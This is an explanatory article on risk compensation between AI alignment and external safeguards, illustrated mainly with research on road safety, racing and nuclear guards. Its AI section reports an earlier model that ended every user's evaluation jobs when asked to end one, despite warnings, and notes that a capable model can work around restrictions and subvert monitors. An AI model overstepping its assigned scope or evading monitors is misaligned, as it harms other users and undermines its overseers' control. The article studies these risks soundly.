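# Risk compensation between model alignment and external safeguards

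## Two kinds of protection and how one could weaken the other

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk because a protection makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. Most of the research on it concerns road traffic. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled the benefit of mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund described the idea as people "using up" their added safety through riskier actions. The same concern arises with artificial intelligence, because developers usually protect an AI system in two ways at once and may neglect one protection when the other improves.

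The first kind of protection is alignment, which is how far a model, because of its training, tries to do what its developers and users legitimately want, including refusing harmful requests. The second is external safeguards, meaning any protections outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds). One example is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. Another is a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not and can block them. Monitors, permission prompts and human review are also safeguards.

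### A coding agent on a server

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. Suppose a company asks one to clean up a server whose disk is nearly full. A well-aligned agent deletes temporary files but asks before deleting a large folder that may hold another team's backups. A badly aligned agent deletes the folder because that frees the most space. Safeguards apply to both agents. For example, the agent's account may lack permission to delete other teams' files, or an engineer may have to approve each deletion.

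A similar incident happened at the AI developer Anthropic. According to the company's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the safety document for a model released to a few customers in April 2026, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation job on a server. The model ended all similar evaluations, for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. The warnings depended on the model heeding them, whereas an account with rights over only that one job would have protected the other evaluations whatever the model did.

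Some protections are hard to classify as alignment or safeguards. A refusal that a model learned in training belongs to alignment because it is copied along with the weights. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request, is outside the weights and so counts as a safeguard, though a weak one against a model that disregards instructions. Classifiers are also safeguards, even when the user cannot tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Anthropic released one model under two names with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has more permissive ones and is available only to vetted users. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the release, describes Fable as the same model with classifiers added on top.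 A blocked request to Fable may therefore come from a classifier and reveal nothing about the model's alignment.

### The two questions

Strong safeguards could reduce the pressure to make models behave well, and trust in a well-behaved model could lead teams to loosen the safeguards around it.

In his essay *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives two reasons for building systems that would stop a capable model from causing harm even if it were misaligned. Developers could then use models that "aren't sufficiently aligned", or they could add a layer of protection in case a model is less aligned than they think. These two uses affect risk differently. If a developer would have released the model anyway, a monitor lowers the risk. If the developer releases the model only because of the monitor, the added risk from a less aligned model offsets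 some of the monitor's benefit. Leike favours the extra layer and doubts that control can justify deploying a model that developers could not otherwise trust, because they cannot be confident how well the model could subvert the monitor. The 2026 post *Blocking monitors are bad* draws the connection more directly, calling control and alignment "partially substitutable" because better control leaves more leeway for alignment failures. This claim rests on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of whether any developer has used the leeway.

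Anthropic has described loosening safeguards as its trust in a model grew. The Mythos Preview system card reports that staff had seen unprecedented reliability and alignment and had "accordingly" come to use the model broadly, often with "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models had. Affordances here are the tools and permissions a model can use. The word "accordingly" means that the people who chose to use the model this way gave its reliability and alignment as the reason. But reliability and alignment improved together, and a company would probably hand more work to a more capable model even if its alignment had stayed the same. The statement shows that trust led to wider use, but not how much of that trust came from alignment.

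*Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date and also said that it likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays the company's explanation by analogy. A careful, seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because the skilled guide takes them on harder climbs, and the added danger can outweigh the guide's care.

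### An accounting of harm

In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the same model, the method rests on a simple observation: for a model to cause harm, it must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed. The company estimates the chance of an attempt under the heading of alignment, and the chance of success under monitoring and security. (Its August 2026 risk report went further and formalised the misalignment threat model, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* recounts.) With two more terms, for how much the model does and how bad each success would be, the observation becomes a formula:

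**expected harm = exposure × share of actions that are harmful attempts × share of attempts not caught × severity**

Exposure means how much people delegate to a system, in terms of the number, length and stakes of the actions it takes. In the arithmetic below, exposure is only the number of actions, and their stakes are counted under severity.

Suppose a model takes a million actions, and 0.1% of them are harmful attempts. A safeguard that catches 90% of those 1,000 attempts lets 100 through, and one that catches 99% lets 10 through. But if the developer then tolerates a model that makes harmful attempts in 1% of its actions, there are 10,000 attempts, and 100 get through again. A better model can also lead the developer to weaken the safeguard. If the model makes a tenth as many harmful attempts as the original, there are only 100, but all of them succeed if the developer removes the safeguard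 because of that record.

| Situation | Actions | Harmful attempts | Share caught | Get through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| Better safeguard | 1 million | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Better safeguard, worse model | 1 million | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |
| Better model, same safeguard | 1 million | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Better model, no safeguard | 1 million | 100 | 0% | 100 |
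| Better safeguard, ten times the use | 10 million | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |

The result in the last row can occur without the team neglecting either protection. The team keeps the better safeguard and the same model but delegates ten times as much. Severity can change too. If the team also gives the agent access to customer records, 100 successes may do far more harm than 100 did before.

The formula treats its terms as separate, but in practice they interact. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview's skill at software and cybersecurity tasks made it better at working around restrictions, so a catch rate measured on a weaker model may not hold for a stronger one. People also act on the catch rate they believe in, which can differ from the actual rate that determines the harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, describes an eleven-month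 gap in classifier coverage for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Anyone who took more risk in those months because of the classifier would have been relying on protection that was partly absent.

### How much of the benefit is lost

The offset share is the part of a protection's expected benefit that is lost because behaviour changes:

**offset share = 1 − (actual fall in harm ÷ expected fall in harm)**

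Suppose a team installs the better safeguard and expects the number of harmful actions that get through to fall from 100 to 10. Encouraged by the improvement, it gives the agent four times as much work, and the number falls only to 40. The expected fall was 90 and the actual fall was 60, so the offset share is one third. A share of 0 means that the change in behaviour offset none of the expected benefit, 1 means that it offset all of it, and anything above 1 means that more harmful actions got through than before. The loss in this example appears in the total but not in the rate per action, because each action is still ten times safer than before.

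Traffic researchers have long used an equivalent measure. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote that the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, so the offset share is −f. In one of the experiments he reviews, drivers sat in a stationary car and judged the last moment when they would still cross in front of an approaching vehicle. The experimenters could switch the waiting car between strong and weak acceleration, and they let the drivers practise with each. Strong acceleration added 0.50 seconds to the physical safety margin, but the drivers accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of the added margin.

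Evans preferred the neutral term "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation" because the usual name assumes an explanation before anyone has established one. He found cases in which changes in users' behavior offset none of the safety gain from a protective measure, and others in which safety fell after the measure was introduced. His warning is fair for AI, where people often start by asserting the explanation. An offset share measures how much of the gain was lost but doesn't identify the cause.

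### Related terms

Crowding out means doing less safety work of one kind because someone has done more of another. A laboratory crowds out alignment work if it cancels a project meant to reduce harmful attempts because its monitor now catches nearly all of them. Risk compensation concerns the risks people take when using the system, as when the team with the nearly full server lets the agent run overnight without approvals. The same monitor can cause both. In the formula, crowding out raises the share of harmful attempts or the share not caught, while heavier use raises exposure.

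Moral hazard means taking less care because another party will bear part of the loss. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, traces the concept to the economics of insurance, where an insurer cannot observe how carefully its customer drives. Unlike risk compensation, moral hazard does not require a prior safety improvement. A company whose agent runs on its customers' servers has a motive to skimp on review if the customers bear the losses from the agent's mistakes, even if the agent has not improved. The two problems can also occur together. Guest and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, discuss risk compensation in AI as the "dangerous valley problem". Their proposed remedies include a licensing regime in which regulators could block deployments that carry more risk than society is willing to accept,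 which makes sense if deployers tolerate more risk than society does.

Some relaxation is also acceptable. Vrolix describes drivers as trading safety against other goods, such as a shorter journey. After a safety measure, a driver gives up some of the added safety for speed and is probably still safer than before. The team that quadrupled its agent's workload is in the same position. The agent does four times as much work, and 40 harmful actions get through instead of 100. Residual risk, the expected harm that remains after all protections and all changes in behaviour, has fallen. If the team understood the safeguard's true strength and would bear the losses itself, the trade was reasonable, even though the offset share is one third. But under some conditions, a well-informed developer will rationally give back the entire gain or more.

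### What would count as evidence

Risk compensation can't be inferred just because two trends coincide. If a company's monitors improve during a year in which its agents also receive wider permissions, the better monitors may have encouraged the company to grant those permissions, or more capable models may have prompted both changes. Researchers have to show that the protection caused the change in behaviour, and then compare the added risk with the protection's benefit.

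*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which experimenters, sometimes wearing a surgical mask, asked pedestrians in Paris for directions from one metre away. Across more than 4,500 encounters, people came 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. The pedestrians' own caution could not explain the difference, because the experimenters decided who met a mask. A virtual-reality experiment with 64 participants tested the reason. Participants chose distances 12 to 18% shorter when a character wore a mask. The effect was strongest among those who thought the mask had cut their risk the most, and there was no credible effect when a mask did not change a participant's estimate of the risk. The researchers then modelled contagion with assumptions chosen to favour compensation. They assumed that a mask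 only halved the risk and that people came 15 centimetres closer. The mask still left people safer, so compensation offset only part of its protection.

Raw accident counts can mislead when they ignore exposure. Evans cites a five-year study in which vehicles hit 177 people at 400 painted pedestrian crosswalks and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. Part of the gap came from heavier foot traffic at the painted crosswalks. Relative to the number of people crossing, the painted crosswalks still had about twice as many casualties, down from nearly six times as many in the raw counts. Counts of AI incidents need the same correction, since a company that delegates ten times as many tasks should expect more failures even if everyone is just as careful.

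Hedlund proposed four conditions, summarised by Vrolix, that make people more likely to compensate for a safety measure: they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. An engineer who sees an agent's clean record every day, wants to finish sooner and can switch off the approval prompts meets all four. A customer who has never heard of the classifier behind a chatbot does not meet the first. A developer could test whether engineers compensate in this way by giving a new monitor to teams in random order and recording which permissions each team grants, how often it skips review and how much harm gets through.

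## Seat belts, anti-lock brakes and race cars

Road-safety researchers have made such comparisons since the 1970s, though seldom with random assignment. Most have had to compare years, states or car models, and many of their disagreements are about what else differed between the groups.

### Peltzman's estimate

In the mid-1960s the US government began requiring safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, padded dashboards, dual brakes, stronger windshields and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. To estimate how many people would have died without these rules, Peltzman modelled earlier death rates using alcohol, youth, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend, according to Vrolix. He then projected the model forward, as far as 1972, and compared the projection with actual deaths. If the rules had saved lives, actual deaths should have been lower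 than projected, but they were not. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his summary that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". This corresponds to an offset share of about 1.

Peltzman explained the result with an economic model in which drivers trade safety for what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A safety device lowers the risk of each extra unit of intensity, so drivers choose more intensity. The model does not predict how much of the added safety this will offset. Peltzman's finding of a complete offset came from his data, which also seemed to show a shift of deaths from drivers to pedestrians and a rise in accidents with property damage. The abstract of his longer treatment, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), is more cautious and describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

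The estimate depends on the model's projection of how safe the roads would have become without the rules. If that projection was too optimistic, the estimate would leave out lives that the rules saved. Critics found numerous errors in the data and showed that the model failed to predict death rates even for years before regulation. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's conclusion with other research in which belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes.

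Later work used better data. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978, adjusting for vehicle type and age. It linked the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. The regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more. In a 1984 study summarised by Vrolix, Crandall and Graham extended the yearly data to 1981 and adjusted for changes in road type, truck traffic and car weight. They found some offsetting behaviour in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but it was much too small to cancel the fall in deaths among car occupants.

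### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk that they are willing to accept, and drivers change how they drive until the risk they feel matches it. A safer car lowers the felt risk, so they speed up or pay less attention until it returns to the target. Over time, the offset share would therefore be 1 for every safety measure that leaves the target unchanged. Wilde concluded that lasting improvements must come from changing how much risk people want to take, for example by rewarding drivers who avoid crashes.

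His supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, but according to Vrolix, accident rates returned to their earlier levels within about a year. Drivers apparently took great care while the new arrangement felt dangerous, then relaxed as they got used to it. This is good evidence that people respond to the danger they perceive, but weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because drivers without such a target would also be careful in an unfamiliar situation and less careful later.

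The main objection to the theory is that it gives no way to measure the target. If deaths fall permanently after a safety measure, a defender can say that the target fell too, and then no result could count against the theory. The theory has done badly when researchers have treated it as a testable prediction. William Evans and John Graham studied US seat-belt laws in 50 states from 1975 to 1987 and found that the laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. Because this was in line with engineers' predictions, Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis. Road deaths per head in the United States also fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, which is hard to reconcile with a stable target.

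### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. In 1938, long before these brakes existed, Gibson and Crooks argued that a driver given better brakes soon learns the new stopping distance and leaves only the same relative margin as before.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports an unusually good test, in which Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned drivers at a Munich taxi company to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. The cabs were otherwise identical, so neither the choice of car nor the type of driver could explain a difference between the groups. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

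The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. An earlier German analysis had predicted that anti-lock brakes on every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Measured by the number of crashes, the taxi drivers' compensation offset roughly the whole expected gain.

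Riskier driving may have offset less of the brakes' benefit when that benefit is measured by harm. Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998) that the two groups had different types of crashes, and that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. He infers a net reduction in harm. A later analysis of one year's accidents at the same company found no difference in severity, so the effect on severity is unsettled. The trial's main weakness is that it studied only professional drivers, who can earn more fares by finishing trips faster. The behavioural data also come from later years than the first accident data, so the trial does not show directly that riskier driving cancelled the benefit.

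Other studies found similar behaviour. Taxis filmed between Oslo and its airport followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds on average if they had anti-lock brakes and 2.8 seconds if they did not. The brakes were not randomly assigned, so something else may explain the difference. In a Canadian experiment with 81 people, those who had been shown how much control anti-lock brakes gave them drove faster through a curve than those who had not.

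Crash records are harder to interpret. Evans compared seven General Motors models that lacked anti-lock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. On wet roads, the newer cars were 32% less likely to run into the car in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. These effects nearly cancel, but the second need not involve risk-taking, since a car that stops quickly is more likely to be hit by a car behind with ordinary brakes. The relative risk of rolling over rose by 39%, with a standard error of 16 points. Drivers may have cornered faster, or they may have braked hard, found that they could still steer and swerved off the road. A British survey by TRL, a transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. One explanation TRL considered was that younger men are physically better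 able to use the brakes. All of these explanations would lower the measured benefit of the brakes, but only some involve risk compensation.

Private buyers choose their own cars, so a simple comparison can credit a device with safety that came from the drivers. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including about 270 who switched to a car with anti-lock brakes and about as many who switched to one with an airbag. Careful drivers were more likely to buy either device. After allowing for this, the researchers found no significant effect of either device on accidents or their severity, and they concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. But they did not observe anyone's speed, and the original sample contained only 16 accidents with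 a clear injury. Engineers had expected airbags to reduce injuries by 20%, or three or four accidents in a group that small, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

Drivers can also compensate by paying less attention, which speed measurements miss. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set time gap behind the one in front. Vrolix describes an experiment on a closed track in which 18 drivers had to press the brake when they saw the brake lights of the car ahead. With the system on, they responded within a safe time about a third less often. In another experiment, 12 people drove at the same speeds and distances with the system as without it, but four of them hit the car in front when the system failed.

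### Seat-belt laws

According to laboratory evidence, seat belts make a crash 40 to 50% less deadly for people in the front seats, but they do not prevent crashes. To find out whether belted drivers become more dangerous, researchers usually look at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because belts can affect these people only by changing how people drive.

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) is the most careful of the large studies. It uses data from the 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, when every state except New Hampshire adopted a general belt law, at different times and with different enforcement. Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only if they were stopped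 for something else.

The researchers' main difficulty was that people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which makes belts look harmful. In a simple comparison, a 1% increase in belt use went with 0.11% more occupant deaths. When they compared each state with itself over time, the same increase went with 0.05% fewer deaths. They then isolated the change in belt use caused by seat belt laws, assuming that the date of each law depended on legislative politics and not on recent deaths. By this estimate, a 1% increase in use cut occupant deaths by 0.13%.

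Deaths outside the car did not change significantly. Cohen and Einav also reproduced some earlier results that had seemed to show compensation, but the effect disappeared once they corrected for people's tendency to buckle up in dangerous conditions. But their test detects careless driving only when it kills people outside the car, and only about 5,000 of them died each year, compared with 35,000 occupants. The test could miss a small effect, or extra risks that fell mainly on drivers.

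Their figures also show how easily an offset share can mislead. The federal government expected to save 5,536 lives a year by raising belt use from 68% to 90%, while Cohen and Einav estimated roughly 1,500 to 3,000. If the government's forecast counts as the expected benefit, the offset share is between 0.46 and 0.73. Yet Cohen and Einav found no significant sign that belted drivers took more risk, and a forecast that was too high produces the same shortfall as a change in behaviour.

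The finding that the laws save occupants' lives has held up. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, a 2023 reassessment by Anderson and colleagues, reproduced the original estimates, added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports an updated estimate of a 5 to 9% reduction in occupant deaths under the stricter kind of law.

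Small experiments have found risk compensation for seat belts, mostly among people who are new to wearing them. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts and found that those who started without a belt sped up once they put one on. In a later Dutch experiment on real roads, committed non-users who were asked to buckle up drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they had without a belt, according to ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* Yet when a new law in Newfoundland raised belt use from 16% to 77%, observers found no increase in risky driving compared with Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Committed non-users are a minority, and may care less about safety than people who buckle up once the law requires it.

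### Stock cars and Formula One

Racing removes many of the differences that complicate road data. In the American stock-car series NASCAR, the organisers specify the safety equipment and record every race. Sobel said in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007) that the data made it possible to compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

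Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that racers drive more recklessly when their cars are safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they used races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Suppose crashes rise in proportion to recklessness and the improvement makes injury in each crash 10% less likely. Injuries then fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their former level, a drop of 8.2% instead of the 10% engineers would have expected, so the offset share is 0.18. Sobel and Nesbit concluded that total injuries still fell, as quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010).

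They also followed five long-serving drivers, who had more accidents as their cars became safer. This rules out reckless newcomers replacing careful veterans as the explanation. But the five were also getting older, and the cars and the competition changed in other ways over those two decades.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a more sudden change, the introduction of a device that restrains the driver's head and neck in a crash. Using data on individual races, they found more accidents on the track and a greater risk to spectators and pit crews. The driver may still have been better off, since the device makes each crash less dangerous. NASCAR also introduced energy-absorbing barriers and a redesigned car during the same decade, so the device's effect is hard to isolate. Andrew Maness, who studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013, estimated that a 10% gain in driver safety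 increased recklessness by as much as 3.8%, which is an offset share of about a third by the same arithmetic as before.

Formula One drivers seem to have offset more of the safety gain. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset share of about 1. The sport was small and unusually dangerous at the time, so a few more or fewer deaths could change the estimate considerably.

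### Bicycle helmets

The evidence on whether helmets make cyclists take more risks is mixed but mostly reassuring. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, cites a meta-analysis that found that helmets reduced injuries and found limited evidence of any negative effects. Among the individual studies it reviews, one found that helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed, and another found that men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on. In a third, cyclists who said they always wore a helmet took part in risky situations more often than those who said they did not. Most of this research compares people who chose to wear a helmet with people who chose not to, and the two groups may differ in caution, fitness or journey length.

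In a laboratory experiment reported in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were testing an eye tracker, which was mounted on a helmet for some and on a baseball cap for others. Those wearing the helmet scored higher on measures of risk-taking and sensation seeking, although the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. The researchers suggest that the helmet brought safety to mind without the participants realising it. If so, the participants were not deliberately trading safety for speed. It is unclear whether the effect carries over to riding in traffic.

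### Who bears the added risk

A seat belt protects a driver who speeds up, but not a pedestrian. Compensation can therefore move harm from one group to another even when the total falls. In a study by William Evans and John Graham, states with the weaker form of enforcement had 8.7% more pedestrian deaths and 14.3% more cyclist deaths after their belt laws. Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, and a study by Harvey and Durbin, requested by Parliament, found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin cautioned that other factors might explain the increases. Cohen and Einav's null result is a reason to doubt the American figures in particular.

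Suppose a law cuts occupant deaths by 8% but raises other road deaths by 10%. If 35,000 people die inside cars each year and 5,000 outside them, the law prevents 2,800 deaths and causes 500. It still prevents 2,300 deaths on net, but the extra deaths offset about 18% of the saving. All of them are among people the law did not protect, so a study that counted only occupants would not detect them.

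Anti-lock brakes seem to do the reverse. US cars with them were in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but in more that killed their own occupants. A driver who can steer while braking may avoid a pedestrian but run off the road. People can also respond to someone else's protection, as the pedestrians in Paris did to masks. Walker measured how closely about 2,500 vehicles passed him on a bicycle and found that drivers left 8.5 centimetres less room when he wore a helmet. A later reanalysis argued that this had no real effect on safety, because most drivers still left more than a metre.

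### When drivers compensate

Hedlund's four conditions explain much of the difference between brakes and belts. The table applies them to each.

| Condition | Anti-lock brakes | Seat belts |
|---|---|---|
| The driver notices the protection | Yes, whenever hard braking goes well | Only partly: the driver feels the strap but not the protection |
| It affects the driver | Yes, braking becomes easier and skidding less likely | Only in a crash; driving itself is unchanged |
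| The driver has a motive to take more risk | Strong for a taxi driver, weaker for most commuters | Weaker, because a crash is still costly to a driver who escapes injury |
| The driver is free to do so | Yes, drivers largely choose their own speed and following distance | Yes, to the same extent |

The two devices differ most on the first two conditions. A driver with new brakes can learn within a day how much later they can brake on a wet road, but nobody learns what a belt does by testing it. Several researchers whom Vrolix reviews concluded from crash data that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes, such as anti-lock brakes or studded tyres, than for equipment that reduces injuries. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* similarly observes that better brakes "invite" people to drive faster, while shatterproof windscreens do not.

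Airbags do not fit this rule well. They only reduce injuries, and drivers cannot feel them working, yet Hoffer and Millner found that injury claims rose, relative to other cars, for 16 of 21 models after airbags became standard. An analysis of fatal crashes in Virginia in 1993 also found that drivers of cars with airbags started an unusually large share of them. Drivers may have compensated because they knew about the airbag from advertising, or the new models may have attracted more aggressive buyers. Among the Washington State drivers, however, the cautious ones bought airbags, which is evidence against the second explanation.

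Motive explains much of the remaining variation. Taxi drivers can earn more by driving faster, and racers can win, so they have more reason than commuters to use added safety to drive faster (a formal model later makes this precise). The clearest cases of a complete offset, the Munich crash counts and the Formula One casualties, both involve such drivers. Even so, NASCAR drivers seem to have kept most of the safety they gained. Compensation also appears in experiments with ordinary motorists, but seat belts and the federal car standards still saved many lives. The road evidence therefore suggests that people will offset some of the benefit of a protection they can feel working, usually well short of all of it, but a large share when driving faster brings them money or wins.

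## Extra guards, software testers and security tools

In an organisation, one group often adds a protection and another responds to it, whereas a driver who brakes later in a safer car is responding to their own protection. When managers hire more guards, the guards already on duty may pay less attention. Programmers may check less of their own work if their company enlarges its test team. Few organisations count their failures as thoroughly as governments count road deaths, so much of the evidence comes from argument, simulation or managers' own accounts.

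### Nuclear guards

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States immediately sent more security forces to its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add more guards and patrols. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could backfire. He treated extra guards as a form of redundancy, the engineering practice of duplicating a critical component so that the system still works if one copy fails. He argued that redundancy can fall short because of common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation.

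Common-mode failure happens when one fault disables every component at once. In Sagan's example, extra engines make an aircraft less likely to lose all its power, but any one engine could also explode and bring down the plane. Suppose that on each flight an engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding, and that the plane can fly on one engine. With two engines, the chance that both stop is 1 in a million, and the chance of an explosion is about 20 in a million. With four engines, a total loss of power becomes almost impossible, but the chance of an explosion doubles to about 40 in a million, which makes the plane nearly twice as dangerous overall.

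Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* recounts another of Sagan's examples, similar to the exploding engine, in which each extra bodyguard makes it more likely that one of them is an infiltrator. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. But guards may have more chances to steal than other employees, and the figure does not show that sites with more guards lose more to theft.

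Social shirking means that people do less because they believe others will do the job. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders, who are slower to help a stranger when other people are present. Bystanders also take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, and a guard who sees colleagues ignore an alarm may make the same mistake.

Overcompensation means officials who feel well protected take on additional dangerous work. They may use risky facilities more heavily or build more of them. The extra guards then have more to protect, and security can fall even though the attackers are no stronger.

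Overcompensation is the only one of these mechanisms that is risk compensation in the strict sense, and it works by raising exposure to risk. Social shirking is closer to crowding out, because each guard does less when others do more. Extra guards could also make a site less safe through common-mode failure, even if nobody's behaviour changed.

### Two people watching one machine

Social shirking is the easiest of the three to test in a laboratory. In an experiment reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people watched an automated process for failures, either alone or in a team. Those who shared the job made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone. The team's combined result was no better than one person's, which corresponds to an offset share of about 1.

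That is a larger loss than you would expect from the drop in individual effort. Suppose one person working alone catches 80% of failures. Two equally careful people who miss failures independently would together catch 96%. If each catches a quarter fewer, they catch 60% individually and 84% together, still slightly more than the 80% one person catches alone. Either the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the remaining gain was too small for the experiment to detect.

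The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams caught more than a single person did. So a second monitor can help if each person knows that someone will notice what they miss.

People may also shirk when their partner is a machine. Thubron's *Working with robots and AI could lead to human complacency* describes a study at the Technical University of Berlin in which participants tended to put in less effort when they believed a robot or other teammate had already done most of the work.

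### Replies to Sagan

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, agreed in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that a larger guard force is more likely to include an infiltrator, but pointed out that it also allows better precautions. A small force may have too few people for a two-man rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. Such rules are routine in organisations that handle nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes.

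Whether more guards add to the danger depends on how the site uses them. Suppose 1 in 100 guards works for the attackers. A force of 10 has about a 10% chance of including at least one infiltrator, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance. If one infiltrator can cause a catastrophe alone, doubling the force nearly doubles the risk. But if the 20 guards work in ten pairs and a catastrophe requires both members of a pair, the chance that at least one pair consists of two infiltrators is only about 0.1%, provided that infiltrators cannot arrange to work together.

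Other replies questioned how far the engineering comparison holds. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2007) reports that Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job if the others fail. Yellman thought that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls. In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004), Carroll argued that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe, and he urged organisations to consider how people operate a system as well as how engineers design it. If Carroll is right, even a backup that does not work may lead people to take more risk, because it can still make them feel safe.

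### A simulated guard force

Because data on nuclear security are scarce, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. The simulation begins with eight guards at two facilities that need five guards each. Administrators take about six months to notice a change in security, and they hire more guards whenever it seems too low. With no other effects in the model, security reaches its target.

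He then added infiltration to the model. Managers can properly supervise only ten guards, infiltration becomes more likely as the force outgrows that limit, and infiltrators make the attackers stronger. Security improved at first but fell before it reached the target. The administrators responded by hiring more guards, which led to more infiltration, and they stopped only when the budget ran out.

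To model social shirking, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards are only 70% as effective when a site has 20% more of them than it needs, and 55% as effective when it has twice as many. At a site that needs 10 guards, 12 would therefore provide as much protection as 8.4 attentive ones, and it would take about 17 to match 10 attentive guards. The simulated administrators keep hiring until security recovers, so Ghaffarzadegan concluded that shirking alone wastes guards but does not cause a backfire. However, an organisation that stopped hiring at 12 would have been better off with 10. When he combined shirking with infiltration, security fell further, because the administrators hired more people to make up for the lost effort.

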